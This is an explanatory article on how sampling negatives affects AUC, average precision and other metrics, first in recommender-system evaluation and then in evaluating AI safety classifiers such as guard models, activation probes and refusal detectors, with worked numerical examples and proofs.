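# Sampled negatives and AUC in the evaluation of AI safety classifiers

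## How recommenders and safety classifiers are scored

Recommender systems choose which films or products to show a user, and AI safety classifiers pick out harmful requests to a chatbot or the chatbot's refusals. Both work by giving every case a score. In 2019 and 2020, recommender researchers found that testing against a small random sample of items, instead of the full catalogue, can reverse which of two systems looks better. One common measure, AUC, was the exception. Developers always test safety classifiers against a sample of harmless material, so the question is whether this distorts their results in the same way and whether using AUC avoids the problem.

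### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A harmful-prompt detector takes a prompt and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher when the prompt is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores above it. A flagged prompt may be blocked, reviewed by a person or checked by a larger model. Prompts that the detector should flag are called positives, and the rest are negatives. Here are nine invented prompts and scores, highest first.

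| Rank | Prompt | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write malware that steals passwords | harmful | 0.92 |
| 2 | How do I kill a Python process? | benign | 0.85 |
| 3 | Write a phishing email from a bank | harmful | 0.80 |
| 4 | How do I build a pipe bomb? | harmful | 0.65 |
| 5 | Explain a famous data breach | benign | 0.40 |
| 6 | A drug recipe, disguised as a short story | harmful | 0.30 |
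| 7 | Give me a recipe for lentil soup | benign | 0.20 |
| 8 | Translate this birthday card | benign | 0.10 |
| 9 | What is the capital of Peru? | benign | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the detector flags the top three prompts. Two of them are among the four harmful prompts, so the true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 0.50. The third is one of the five benign prompts, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.20. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector catches all four harmful prompts but also flags the data-breach question, which doubles the FPR to 0.40. A threshold together with its TPR and FPR is called an operating point.

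In practice, the threshold often depends only on the benign prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They allowed a false-positive rate of 1% or 5% and set the threshold so that only that share of a benign calibration set scored above it.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves down the list. In the example, each harmful prompt moves the curve up by a quarter and each benign prompt moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) therefore consists of five equally wide columns, one per benign prompt. Each column's height is the share of harmful prompts that score higher than that benign prompt: 0.25 for the Python question, 0.75 for the data breach and 1 for each of the other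 three. The AUC is the average of these heights, 0.80.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four harmful and five benign prompts make 20 pairs. The malware request outscores all five benign prompts, the phishing and bomb requests outscore four each, and the disguised recipe outscores three. That is 16 of 20 pairs, or 0.80. AUC is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpreted AUC this way for doctors' ratings of diseased and healthy subjects, and pointed out that the long-established Wilcoxon rank statistic estimates the same probability. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their sizes or on any threshold.

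### Precision and prevalence

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. At the 0.70 threshold it is two out of three. Average precision extends this to the whole ranked list by taking the mean of the precision at each harmful prompt's rank. The harmful prompts are at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, and their mean is 0.77. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Papers on safety classifiers also often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold. At the 0.70 threshold, F1 is 0.57.

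Average precision is top-heavy, meaning it gives most of its credit to the first few ranks, whereas AUC counts every pair equally. If the Python question and the malware request swap places at the top of the list, one of the 20 pairs flips, so AUC drops by 0.05, while average precision drops by 0.125. If the data-breach question and the disguised recipe instead swap places at ranks 5 and 6, which is an improvement, AUC rises by the same 0.05, but average precision rises by only 0.03.

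The metrics also differ in how they respond to prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive. In the example, prevalence is four in nine, or 44%, far higher than is likely for a public chatbot. If every benign prompt appeared ten times with the same score, prevalence would fall to 7%. TPR, FPR and AUC would not change, but precision at the 0.70 threshold would fall from two thirds to one sixth, and average precision from 0.77 to 0.39.

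### What the detectors are

Harmful-prompt detectors usually take one of three forms. One is the guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step), and the score comes from that token's probability. *TWGuard* (2026) explains that the score is p if the model writes "unsafe" with probability p, and 1 − p if it writes "safe" with probability p.

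Some guard models let users adjust strictness only coarsely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the largest version of the model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The two modes are operating points of the same model, so a reader who saw the scores for only one would misjudge how good the model is.

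A probe is a much smaller classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes as its input the internal activations of the model already answering the user. The model computes those activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for cyber-attack requests perform comparably to a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) score every token as it comes, so they can work while the model is still writing.

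The option that takes more compute is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model with written instructions to decide whether a text is harmful. The judge that Kramár and colleagues used returns a decision and no score, so it has one operating point and no curve. Counting ties as half still gives such a detector an AUC, equal to (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, but this is not comparable with the AUC of a graded score. If the detector in the nine-prompt example reported only its decisions at a threshold of 0.70, its AUC would be 0.65 instead of 0.80, although its underlying scores would be the same.

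A refusal detector decides whether a model's answer is a refusal, so its positives are refusals and its negatives are compliant answers. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, explain why a harm detector cannot replace it. If a user asks a chatbot how to kill a Python process, a helpful answer and a refusal are both harmless, but measuring how often models refuse reasonable requests requires telling them apart. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, list keyword search, a trained classifier and a language model judge as the options for detecting refusals.

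*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked refusal detectors against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models, 94 of them refusals. Keyword matching, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", had a precision of 93.0% but found only 56.4% of the refusals, because many models decline indirectly. A fine-tuned judge found 92.6%, with a precision of 87.0%. The keywords wrongly flagged about 4% of compliant answers, and the judge about 12%. The judge is probably the better tool for most purposes, but these are two operating points, and neither is better on both refusals found and false positives. The human labels are also uncertain for borderline answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found 96.3% agreement between the WildGuard classifier and human annotators. The disputed answers included some that asked for clarification or gave partial help, and the annotators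 disagreed among themselves about these.

The metric a paper reports depends partly on the kind of detector. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, papers commonly report AUC and AUPRC for detectors that use a model's internals. Guard models are more often compared on F1. The Qwen Team uses it throughout, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares a new guard model with seven existing families, uses AUPRC and F1 as its main metrics. So even if AUC is robust to sampling, that result would not apply to a large part of the published comparisons, which use other metrics.

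### How researchers test recommenders

Testing a recommender on live users is slow and risks annoying them, so most academic work uses records of past behaviour. The tester hides some of the users' choices, trains the system on the rest, and checks whether it recommends the hidden ones. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe how the field first scored systems on predicting star ratings, and later treated recommendation as a ranking problem and adopted metrics from search engine research.

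In the simplest version, which Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, analyse, there is one hidden item per user. The recommender ranks all n items in the pool, and the hidden item lands at some rank r, where 1 is the top. A metric turns r into a number:

- AUC = (n − r)/(n − 1)
- Recall at k = 1 if r ≤ k, and 0 otherwise
- Average precision = 1/r
- NDCG = 1/log₂(r + 1)

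NDCG stands for normalized discounted cumulative gain, and it is a gentler version of average precision. The tester averages the chosen metric over all users. With a pool of 10,000 items the four behave very differently:

| Rank r | AUC | Recall at 10 | Average precision | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1 | 1.0000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 0.9991 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.289 |
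| 400 | 0.9601 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.116 |
| 5,000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |

An item at rank 400 has an AUC of 0.96, even though it is useless to someone who looks at one screen of suggestions. Krichene and Rendle note that moving an item from rank 101 to rank 100 raises AUC as much as moving it from 2 to 1. The other three metrics give more weight to the top ranks, which recommender researchers generally want because users seldom scroll far.

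These are the same AUC and average precision as in the nine-prompt example, cut down to a single positive. The AUC formula is the share of the other n − 1 items that rank below the hidden one, which is the pair count again. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, also gives the general version for several relevant items. If R is the number of relevant items and r̄ their mean rank,

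AUC = (n − (R − 1)/2 − r̄)/(n − R).

For the nine prompts, n = 9, R = 4 and the mean rank of the harmful prompts is 3.5, so AUC = (9 − 1.5 − 3.5)/5 = 0.80, as before.

### The two settings side by side

A harmful prompt corresponds to the hidden item, and benign traffic corresponds to the catalogue. If each harmful prompt in the example is ranked separately against the five benign ones, like a hidden item in a pool of six, the ranks are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The single-item AUCs are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.80, exactly the AUC of the full list. Average precision differs between the two methods. The mean of 1/r over those four ranks is 0.58, while the full list scores 0.77, because the precision at each harmful prompt also counts the harmful prompts ranked above it. Results about average precision in recommender research therefore need some adjustment before they apply to detectors.

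A recommender ranks items separately for each user, so it doesn't matter if one user's scores are all higher than another's. A detector scores every prompt on one scale and applies one threshold. For example, a detector might give a harmful short prompt 0.6 and a benign short prompt 0.2, but a harmful long prompt 0.9 and a benign long prompt 0.7. It ranks perfectly within each length, but when the prompts are pooled, the benign long prompt outscores the harmful short one and AUC falls to 0.75. Averaging the AUC for each length, as a per-user average does for each user, would miss this problem because both AUCs are 1.

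The negatives also come from different sources. In a recommender test, an "irrelevant" item is usually one that the user has no record of choosing, though they might have liked it. Safety researchers mostly have people or other models judge whether a prompt is harmful. This is more direct, but the labels are still noisy. Rao and colleagues used three annotators per item, and their agreement on prompt harm had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

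The most important difference here is that a recommender's catalogue is finite and can be listed in full. A researcher who samples 100 items does so to save computing time, and can always rank the whole catalogue later to see how sampling changed the results. Nobody can do this with benign prompts. Goh and colleagues call the space of possible prompts almost infinite, and the prompts that people will send next month do not exist yet. Testers have only the prompts they managed to collect. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. Kramár and colleagues had access to Google's own traffic, and deliberately took their test prompts from a different product than their training prompts. They added hard negatives, harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, which experts had picked out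 by hand. These are also a sample, but not a random sample of anything users send.

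## How sampled candidates reverse comparisons between recommenders

To find the exact rank of a hidden item, a tester has to score every item in the catalogue for that user. With 50,000 test users and two million items, that takes 100 billion scores for each version of the system. Ranking each hidden item against 100 random items takes only about five million.

Li, Jin and colleagues, in *On Item-Sampling Evaluation for Recommender System*, trace the use of sampled items to Yehuda Koren, who ranked each target movie against 1,000 random ones in 2008. Deep-learning papers adopted the method from 2015, often with far fewer items. The papers that Rendle lists used 100 sampled items for catalogues of 4,000 to two million, and others used 50 or 200. Li and colleagues point out that smaller organisations may lack the resources for full rankings, and that a sampled test is useful for screening ideas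 even if a full one follows.

### What consistency means

Sampling obviously changes the value of a metric, since it is much easier to come in the top 10 of 100 than the top 10 of 10,000. This wouldn't matter much if the better recommender still got the higher score. Rendle turned that requirement into a definition. Fix a set of test cases, and let r be the exact rank of the hidden item in a test case and s its rank among the sampled items. A metric M is consistent under sampling if, for every two recommenders A and B,

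mean of M(r) for A > mean of M(r) for B

exactly when

E[mean of M(s) for A] > E[mean of M(s) for B].

E is the expected value, the average over endless repetitions of the random draw. A metric can therefore put two recommenders in the wrong order in a single draw and still be consistent. But if its expected value misorders even one pair, the metric is inconsistent.

### Three recommenders and 10,000 items

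Rendle's example has three invented recommenders, five test cases and a catalogue of 10,000 items. Recommender A always puts the hidden item at rank 100. B puts it at rank 40 twice and does badly on the other three. C puts it at rank 2 once and is mediocre or poor on the rest. Rendle computed the exact metrics, then ranked each hidden item against 99 random others and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

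| | Ranks of the hidden items | AUC, exact | AUC, sampled | Average precision, exact | Average precision, sampled | Recall at 10, exact | Recall at 10, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.567 |

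On the full catalogue, C has ten times the average precision of either of the other two recommenders, but on the sample it has the lowest of the three. A's recall at 10 rises from zero on the full catalogue to a perfect score on the sample, even though A never ranks a hidden item near the top 10 of the full catalogue. Sampling also moves A from second place to first on NDCG. AUC is the only one of these metrics that keeps the same values and ranks the recommenders in the same order.

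B and C differ little in sampled average precision, so a single draw could easily reverse their order. The gap between A and C is larger. The standard deviations across repetitions were 0.129 for A and 0.050 for C, so A would score higher than C in most single draws.

### Where the reversal comes from

Suppose the tester draws m items at random, with replacement, from the n − 1 items other than the hidden one. Of those, r − 1 rank above the hidden item, so each draw has a probability

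p = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

of producing an item that beats it. The number of sampled items that beat it, X, follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability p. The sampled rank is s = 1 + X. Drawing without replacement gives a hypergeometric distribution instead, with similar results.

On average, the sampled rank is 1 + m(r − 1)/(n − 1), which is a straight-line function of the true rank. AUC is also a straight-line function of rank, so on average it orders recommenders the same way with sampled candidates as with the full set. Top-heavy metrics are curved functions of rank, and sampling distorts them in two ways. First, it compresses the scale. With 99 negatives, true ranks of 2 and 100 become average sampled ranks of 1.01 and 1.98, so a metric designed to distinguish the 2nd item from the 100th is computed from numbers close to 1 and 2. Second, the random draw adds noise,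 because an item at rank 100 sometimes comes first in its sample and sometimes third or fourth.

For average precision, which is 1/s with a single hidden item, the expected value has a simple form:

E[1/s] = Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ / (i + 1), summed over i from 0 to m.

Since C(m, i)/(i + 1) = C(m + 1, i + 1)/(m + 1), the sum becomes a binomial distribution with m + 1 trials that lacks only its zero term, and

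E[1/s] = [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹] / [(m + 1)p].

If the hidden item is truly first, p is 0 and the sampled value is always 1. For recall at k, the expected value is the probability that at most k − 1 of the m sampled items beat the hidden one. These formulas give the credit that each true rank earns with 99 negatives:

| True rank | Exact average precision | Expected sampled average precision | Chance of reaching the sampled top 10 |
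|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.0250 | 0.829 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.637 | 1.00 |
| 212 | 0.0047 | 0.418 | 1.00 |
| 743 | 0.0013 | 0.135 | 0.80 |
| 5,342 | 0.0002 | 0.019 | 0.00 |

Rank 2 is worth 50 times as much as rank 100 on the full catalogue, but only 1.6 times as much on the sample. On the sample, C's one excellent result therefore counts for little more than each of A's five moderate ones, which together outweigh it.

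The expression 1 − p equals (n − r)/(n − 1), which is the AUC of the hidden item. If AUC raised to the power m + 1 is close to zero, the expected sampled average precision is proportional to 1/(r − 1), which is close to the correct shape, 1/r. For an item at rank 100, about 300 sampled items bring the AUC term below 0.05. For an item at rank 2, it takes about 30,000, three times the size of the catalogue. Sampling therefore causes the most distortion at the top ranks, which top-heavy metrics are meant to measure.

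### The order depends on the sample size

Rendle also varied the number of sampled items and found that average precision could support almost any conclusion about the three recommenders. The formula gives these expected values:

| Sampled items | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.922 | A, C, B |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.381 | 0.407 | A, C, B |
| 99 | 0.637 | 0.341 | 0.326 | A, B, C |
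| 200 | 0.434 | 0.282 | 0.266 | A, B, C |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.178 | 0.223 | C, A, B |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.204 | C, then A and B level |
| Full catalogue | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 | C, then A and B level |

Even with 1,000 sampled items, a tenth of the catalogue, C's measured average precision is twice its true value. Recall at 10 is even more sensitive to sampling, and its ranking of the recommenders doesn't stabilize until the sample reaches about 5,000 items.

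The top row shows what happens in the limit. With one sampled item, the hidden item comes either first or second. It comes first with probability (n − r)/(n − 1), so for any metric M,

E[M(s)] = M(2) + [M(1) − M(2)] × (n − r)/(n − 1).

The last factor is AUC again. Average precision becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × AUC, and NDCG becomes 0.63 + 0.37 × AUC. Every metric that scores first place above second now orders recommenders exactly as AUC does. Recall at 2 or more gives first and second place the same score, so it is always 1 and can't be used to compare recommenders. As the sample grows, the metrics move slowly away from AUC and towards their exact versions. In the example, average precision still gives the AUC order at 50 sampled items. Sampled average precision is therefore something between average precision and AUC, and the mixture depends on m and n.

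### Tests on real recommenders

A reversal is possible with invented ranks, but real recommenders might never differ in the way it requires. Krichene and Rendle checked this on MovieLens, a set of movie ratings, with 6,040 test users. They hid each user's most recently rated movie and had each recommender rank it against 100 sampled movies. Recommender X used matrix factorization, which describes each user and each movie by a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict a match. Y and Z used two versions of item-based collaborative filtering, which recommends movies similar to those the user already chose.

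Recommender Z was best in the top 10, but it put the hidden movie in the worst group of ranks for more than 1,600 users. X put 2,310 hidden movies in its top 100 and fewer than 300 in the bottom half of the list. Y was in between.

Z scored best on the exact versions of recall at 10, NDCG at 10 and average precision, followed by Y and then X. Sampled recall reversed this order completely. Sampled NDCG and sampled average precision kept Z ahead of Y but moved X from last to first. AUC gave the same order with and without sampling.

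Krichene and Rendle repeated the sampling 100 times and the results barely changed. More repetitions only bring the average closer to the sampled metric's expected value, which puts the recommenders in the wrong order. The small spread may even mislead, because a researcher will naturally trust a recommender that wins every run. For the same reason, more test users don't help. A larger sample for each user does help, but the uncorrected metrics needed more than 1,000 movies, about a third of the catalogue, to put X and Y in the right order, and a sample that large loses most of the computation saved by sampling.

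This is one dataset and three recommenders, which the researchers chose to study the metrics. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, give a better idea of how often sampling changes the order. They ranked eight recommenders on 23 product categories from Amazon, once with the full catalogue and once with 10, 50 or 100 sampled items, and computed the rank correlation between the two orderings. A correlation of 1 means that they agree completely. These are the averages over the 23 categories for uniform sampling, in which every item is equally likely to be drawn:

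| Metric | 10 sampled items | 50 sampled items | 100 sampled items | Pairs in the wrong order at 100, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.804 | 2.4 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.695 | 0.788 | 0.804 | 2.2 |
| Mean average precision | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 1.8 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.793 | 0.813 | 1.6 |

With 100 sampled items, roughly one in 12 to 17 comparisons comes out wrong. A complete reversal like the one on MovieLens is probably unusual. But papers often report small improvements, so the wrong comparison could be the one between the new system and its closest rival.

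At 100 samples, the correlation for AUC is below 1 and hardly better than for the other metrics, even though AUC is consistent. Consistency is a property of the expected value, so two recommenders with nearly equal AUC can still change places in a particular draw. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the recommenders on validation data under each configuration, so the systems themselves may have differed slightly. Either could explain the result, and the published averages don't separate the two effects. When the researchers sampled popular items more often, agreement fell for every metric, including AUC.

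Other evidence is mixed. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) describes earlier work on MovieLens in which the order of three matrix factorization models depended on the evaluation method, and other work in which two models kept their order. Some researchers now report both sampled metrics and full rankings. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) does this for BERT4Rec, a system that predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. It includes sampled metrics for comparison with the original BERT4Rec tests, which used 100 negatives drawn by popularity.

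### Correcting the sampled rank

Because the cause is known exactly, one can try to undo it. The simplest correction that Krichene and Rendle propose is to scale the sampled rank back up before applying the metric:

estimated rank = 1 + (s − 1)(n − 1)/m.

On average, the corrected rank equals the true rank. With 10,000 items and 99 negatives, coming second in the sample counts as rank 102, and third as rank 203. The correction takes one line of code. On MovieLens, it did better than the uncorrected metric in every pairwise comparison. *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) applies the same idea to training, where some methods use an item's rank to decide how much to adjust the model.

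However, an unbiased estimate of the rank does not give an unbiased estimate of a nonlinear function of the rank. An item that comes first in its sample still counts as rank 1, and an item whose true rank is 100 comes first in 37% of draws. For the three recommenders above, the correction gives expected average precisions of about 0.38 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C. All three are closer to the truth than before, but the order is still wrong. The correction also erased the difference between recall at 10 and NDCG at 10 on MovieLens, because any hidden item that wasn't first in its sample had an estimated rank beyond 10.

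A more ambitious approach discards the original metric and looks for the best replacement. There are only m + 1 possible sampled ranks, so a corrected metric is a list of m + 1 numbers, one for each. Krichene and Rendle choose the list that minimises

Σ { (E[M̂(s) | r] − M(r))² + γ Var[M̂(s) | r] }, summed over all true ranks r.

M̂ is the corrected metric. The squared term is the bias at each true rank, the second term is the variance, and γ sets the weight on the variance. This is a regularised least-squares problem with an exact solution. The version above gives every true rank the same weight because the real distribution of ranks is unknown.

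No choice of numbers removes the bias at every rank, because the expected value is always a polynomial in p of degree at most m. With one sampled item it is a straight line, and with 100 it still can't exactly match the steep drop of 1/r over thousands of ranks. Moving γ towards zero brings the curve closer, but the numbers in the list then swing sharply. These swings cancel out over many users, but they make the result noisier.

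With γ = 0.1, the corrected metric ranked X and Y correctly with fewer than 60 sampled movies, while the uncorrected metric needed more than 1,000. It ranked the better recommender higher in over 90% of repetitions for every comparison except Y against Z on average precision. Users of the correction have to choose γ and should repeat the test with different random samples. The correction also adds noise, which makes it harder to show that a real difference is statistically significant. Krichene and Rendle still recommend avoiding sampling where possible, because some bias always remains.

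### The case for keeping sampled tests

Dong Li, Ruoming Jin and colleagues gave a more optimistic answer in *On Sampling Top-K Recommendation Evaluation*, published in 2020. They argued that sampled recall is an accurate measurement of recall at a different cut-off. In Li and colleagues' later account, sampled recall at k is close to exact recall at

f(k) = (k − ½)(n − 1)/m + ½, rounded down.

For the three recommenders, f(10) is 960, so sampled recall at 10 should approximate exact recall at 960. Exact recall at 960 is 1.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, which very closely matches Rendle's sampled recall at 10 of 1.000, 0.400 and 0.567. Sampled recall at 10 therefore reflects performance over roughly the top 960 suggestions rather than the top 10, and few people would design a recommender around that many. With 99 negatives, the lowest exact cut-off that sampled recall can approximate is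 f(1) = 51.

Sampling does not reverse a comparison in expectation if one recommender has recall at least as high as another's at every cut-off from 1 to n. Its expected sampled recall is then at least as high too, for any cut-off and any sample size. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (Li, 2023) proves this by matching each user of the better recommender with a user of the worse one whose hidden item ranks no higher. A higher true rank never lowers an item's chance of reaching the sampled top k. The same matching works for average precision and NDCG, since neither increases when an item's rank gets worse.

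Sampling can therefore reverse a comparison only when the two recommenders' recall curves cross. C beats A at every cut-off from 2 to 99, and A beats C from 100 onwards. On MovieLens, Z leads in the top 10 and X leads further down. This largely reconciles the two groups. Rendle's definition covers every possible pair of recommenders, including pairs whose curves cross. Li and colleagues compared five recommenders on Yelp reviews, with 25,815 items, and found curves of similar shape whose differences remained after sampling. But a researcher who has only sampled results can't be sure whether the curves cross, because a crossing among the top 50 ranks is hard to detect in a sample of 100.

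Later methods estimate the true ranks of the whole user population. A single sampled rank gives little information about one user, but the sampled ranks of thousands of users follow a mixture of binomial distributions, one for each true rank. In 2021, Jin and colleagues introduced two ways to estimate the share of users at each true rank from this mixture. Maximum likelihood starts with a guess at these shares, computes which true ranks probably produced each sampled rank, updates the shares and repeats until they settle. The other method chooses the most evenly spread shares that still fit the sampled ranks. With either method, researchers can then compute any metric from the estimated shares.

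In *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) combined this with the approach of Krichene and Rendle. Their estimator minimises an upper bound on the expected squared error, and this replaces the hand-picked γ with a term that shrinks as the number of users grows. They measured the average relative error for recall at cut-offs from 1 to 50, with samples of 100. For a linear recommender called EASE on the Yelp data, the error was 18.6% with the older bias-variance correction and 4.8% with the new estimator. Most of that improvement came from the estimated distribution of ranks, since using it in the older correction in place of equal weights reduced the error to 6.1%. For two other recommenders on the same data, the new estimator's error was still 12% to 15%.

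Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to what they call a blind spot. With 10,000 items and a sample of 100, ranking first in the sample means only that the hidden item is probably in the top 1%. No estimator can determine from that sample where in the top 1% the item ranks. They propose that when the hidden item comes first, the tester doubles the sample and ranks the item again, repeating this until another item beats it or the sample reaches a ceiling, which they suggest setting at 10% to 15% of the catalogue.

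This adaptive method did well. On Pinterest data with 9,916 items, it cut the error in NDCG for EASE from about 4% to 1.5%, using 308 items per user on average against a fixed 500. On Yelp it improved four of the five recommenders and made no difference to the other. The researchers also counted how often each method found the best of five recommenders in 100 repetitions, here for the Pinterest data at a cut-off of 10:

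| Metric | Estimators with a fixed sample | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 67 to 73 | 78 |
| NDCG | 58 to 60 | 84 |
| Average precision | 52 to 57 | 68 |

Picking at random would succeed 20 times. The adaptive method is clearly the best of these, but it still chose the wrong winner in about a third of the repetitions when judged by average precision. This falls short of the 2020 claim that sampled recall can consistently predict the correct winners, at least for the short lists that recommender researchers care about most.

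Another way to save time is to sample users and rank the full catalogue for each of them. This causes no bias because every rank is exact, and the only error comes from sampling the users. Li and colleagues calculate that 1,067 users are enough to estimate recall to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, and 9,604 users to within one point. Comparing two recommenders takes about twice as many users. Sampling users saves less time than sampling items, however. On the Pinterest data, ranking every item for 9,604 users requires about 95 million scores, while ranking 100 items for all 55,187 users requires 5.5 million.

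All the corrections that work from sampled items assume that the tester knows the size of the catalogue and drew the items from it uniformly. Both conditions are easy to meet for a recommender but impossible for a harmful-prompt detector, because nobody can list all the benign prompts.

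## Why random sampling leaves AUC unbiased but noisy

AUC needs none of these corrections. The expected AUC on a random sample of negatives equals the AUC on the full set, whatever the sample size, and the tester doesn't have to know how many negatives exist. But the AUC from a single sample can still be far from that value.

### The proof from ranks

Rendle proves this for one hidden item at rank r among n, tested against m random others. As before, X is the number of sampled items that beat the hidden one, so its sampled rank is s = 1 + X. The hidden item and the sample make m + 1 items, and the formula (n − r)/(n − 1) becomes

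sampled AUC = (m + 1 − s)/m = 1 − X/m.

The average of X is m(r − 1)/(n − 1), so

E[sampled AUC] = 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1) = (n − r)/(n − 1).

The sample size cancels, leaving the exact AUC. The substitution works because sampled AUC, unlike average precision, is a linear function of X. The proof uses only the average of X, so it also holds when the tester draws without replacement.

For example, an item at rank 400 of 10,000 has an AUC of 0.9601. If the tester samples only one other item, the estimated AUC is 1 for 96.01% of draws and 0 for the rest. The average over draws equals the true AUC, although no single draw can give 0.96.

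### The proof from pairs

A detector test has many positives, so AUC has to be defined over pairs of harmful and benign prompts. Each benign prompt has a column under the ROC curve whose height is the fraction of harmful prompts that score above it, with ties counting half, and AUC is the average of these heights. A random sample of benign prompts therefore gives a random sample of heights, whose mean is an unbiased estimate of the population mean. The same argument applies to the harmful prompts if they are also a random sample, drawn separately.

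The nine-prompt example, with heights of 0.25 (Python), 0.75 (data breach) and 1 (three easy prompts), is small enough to check in full. There are ten ways to draw two of the five benign prompts:

| Benign prompts drawn | Number of draws | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and data breach | 1 | 0.500 | 0.771 |
| Python and an easy one | 3 | 0.625 | 0.804 |
| Data breach and an easy one | 3 | 0.875 | 0.950 |
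| Two easy ones | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of the ten draws | | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| All five benign prompts | | 0.800 | 0.771 |

Unlike average precision, AUC averaged over the random samples equals its value on the full set of negatives. But the AUCs from the individual samples range from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to a perfect 1.

### What the proofs assume

Every negative in the population of interest must have the same chance of entering the sample. For a recommender, that means drawing uniformly from the catalogue, without favouring popular items. For a detector, the population is usually the benign traffic it will face in use, and few public benchmarks are random samples of that traffic.

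The scores must also not depend on the sample. This condition fails if a detector rescales its scores to fit each test batch, or if a developer tunes the detector on the test prompts. Selecting the best of several versions also introduces bias. If a developer tests 20 versions on one sample and reports the best, the reported AUC is too high on average, even though each version's AUC is unbiased on its own, because the best version was selected partly for how well it happened to do on that sample.

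Finally, the tester must treat ties the same way throughout. The proof works for any fixed rule, but giving each tie half credit produces the usual area under the curve. Breaking ties at random gives the same result as half credit on average.

### The error in a single test

Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of AUC, the typical distance between one test's result and the true value. With θ for the true AUC, P harmful prompts and N benign ones,

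SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (PN).

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful prompts both outscore one random benign prompt. Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful prompt outscores two random benign ones. Both depend on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). Hanley and McNeil found that other common shapes give similar standard errors when the harmful and benign groups are the same size.

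For an AUC of 0.98 with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, Q₁ is 0.96078, Q₂ is 0.97010 and θ² is 0.96040. The three terms in the brackets are 0.020, 0.038 and 0.960. Dividing their sum by 10,000 gives a variance of 0.000102, so the standard error is 0.0101.

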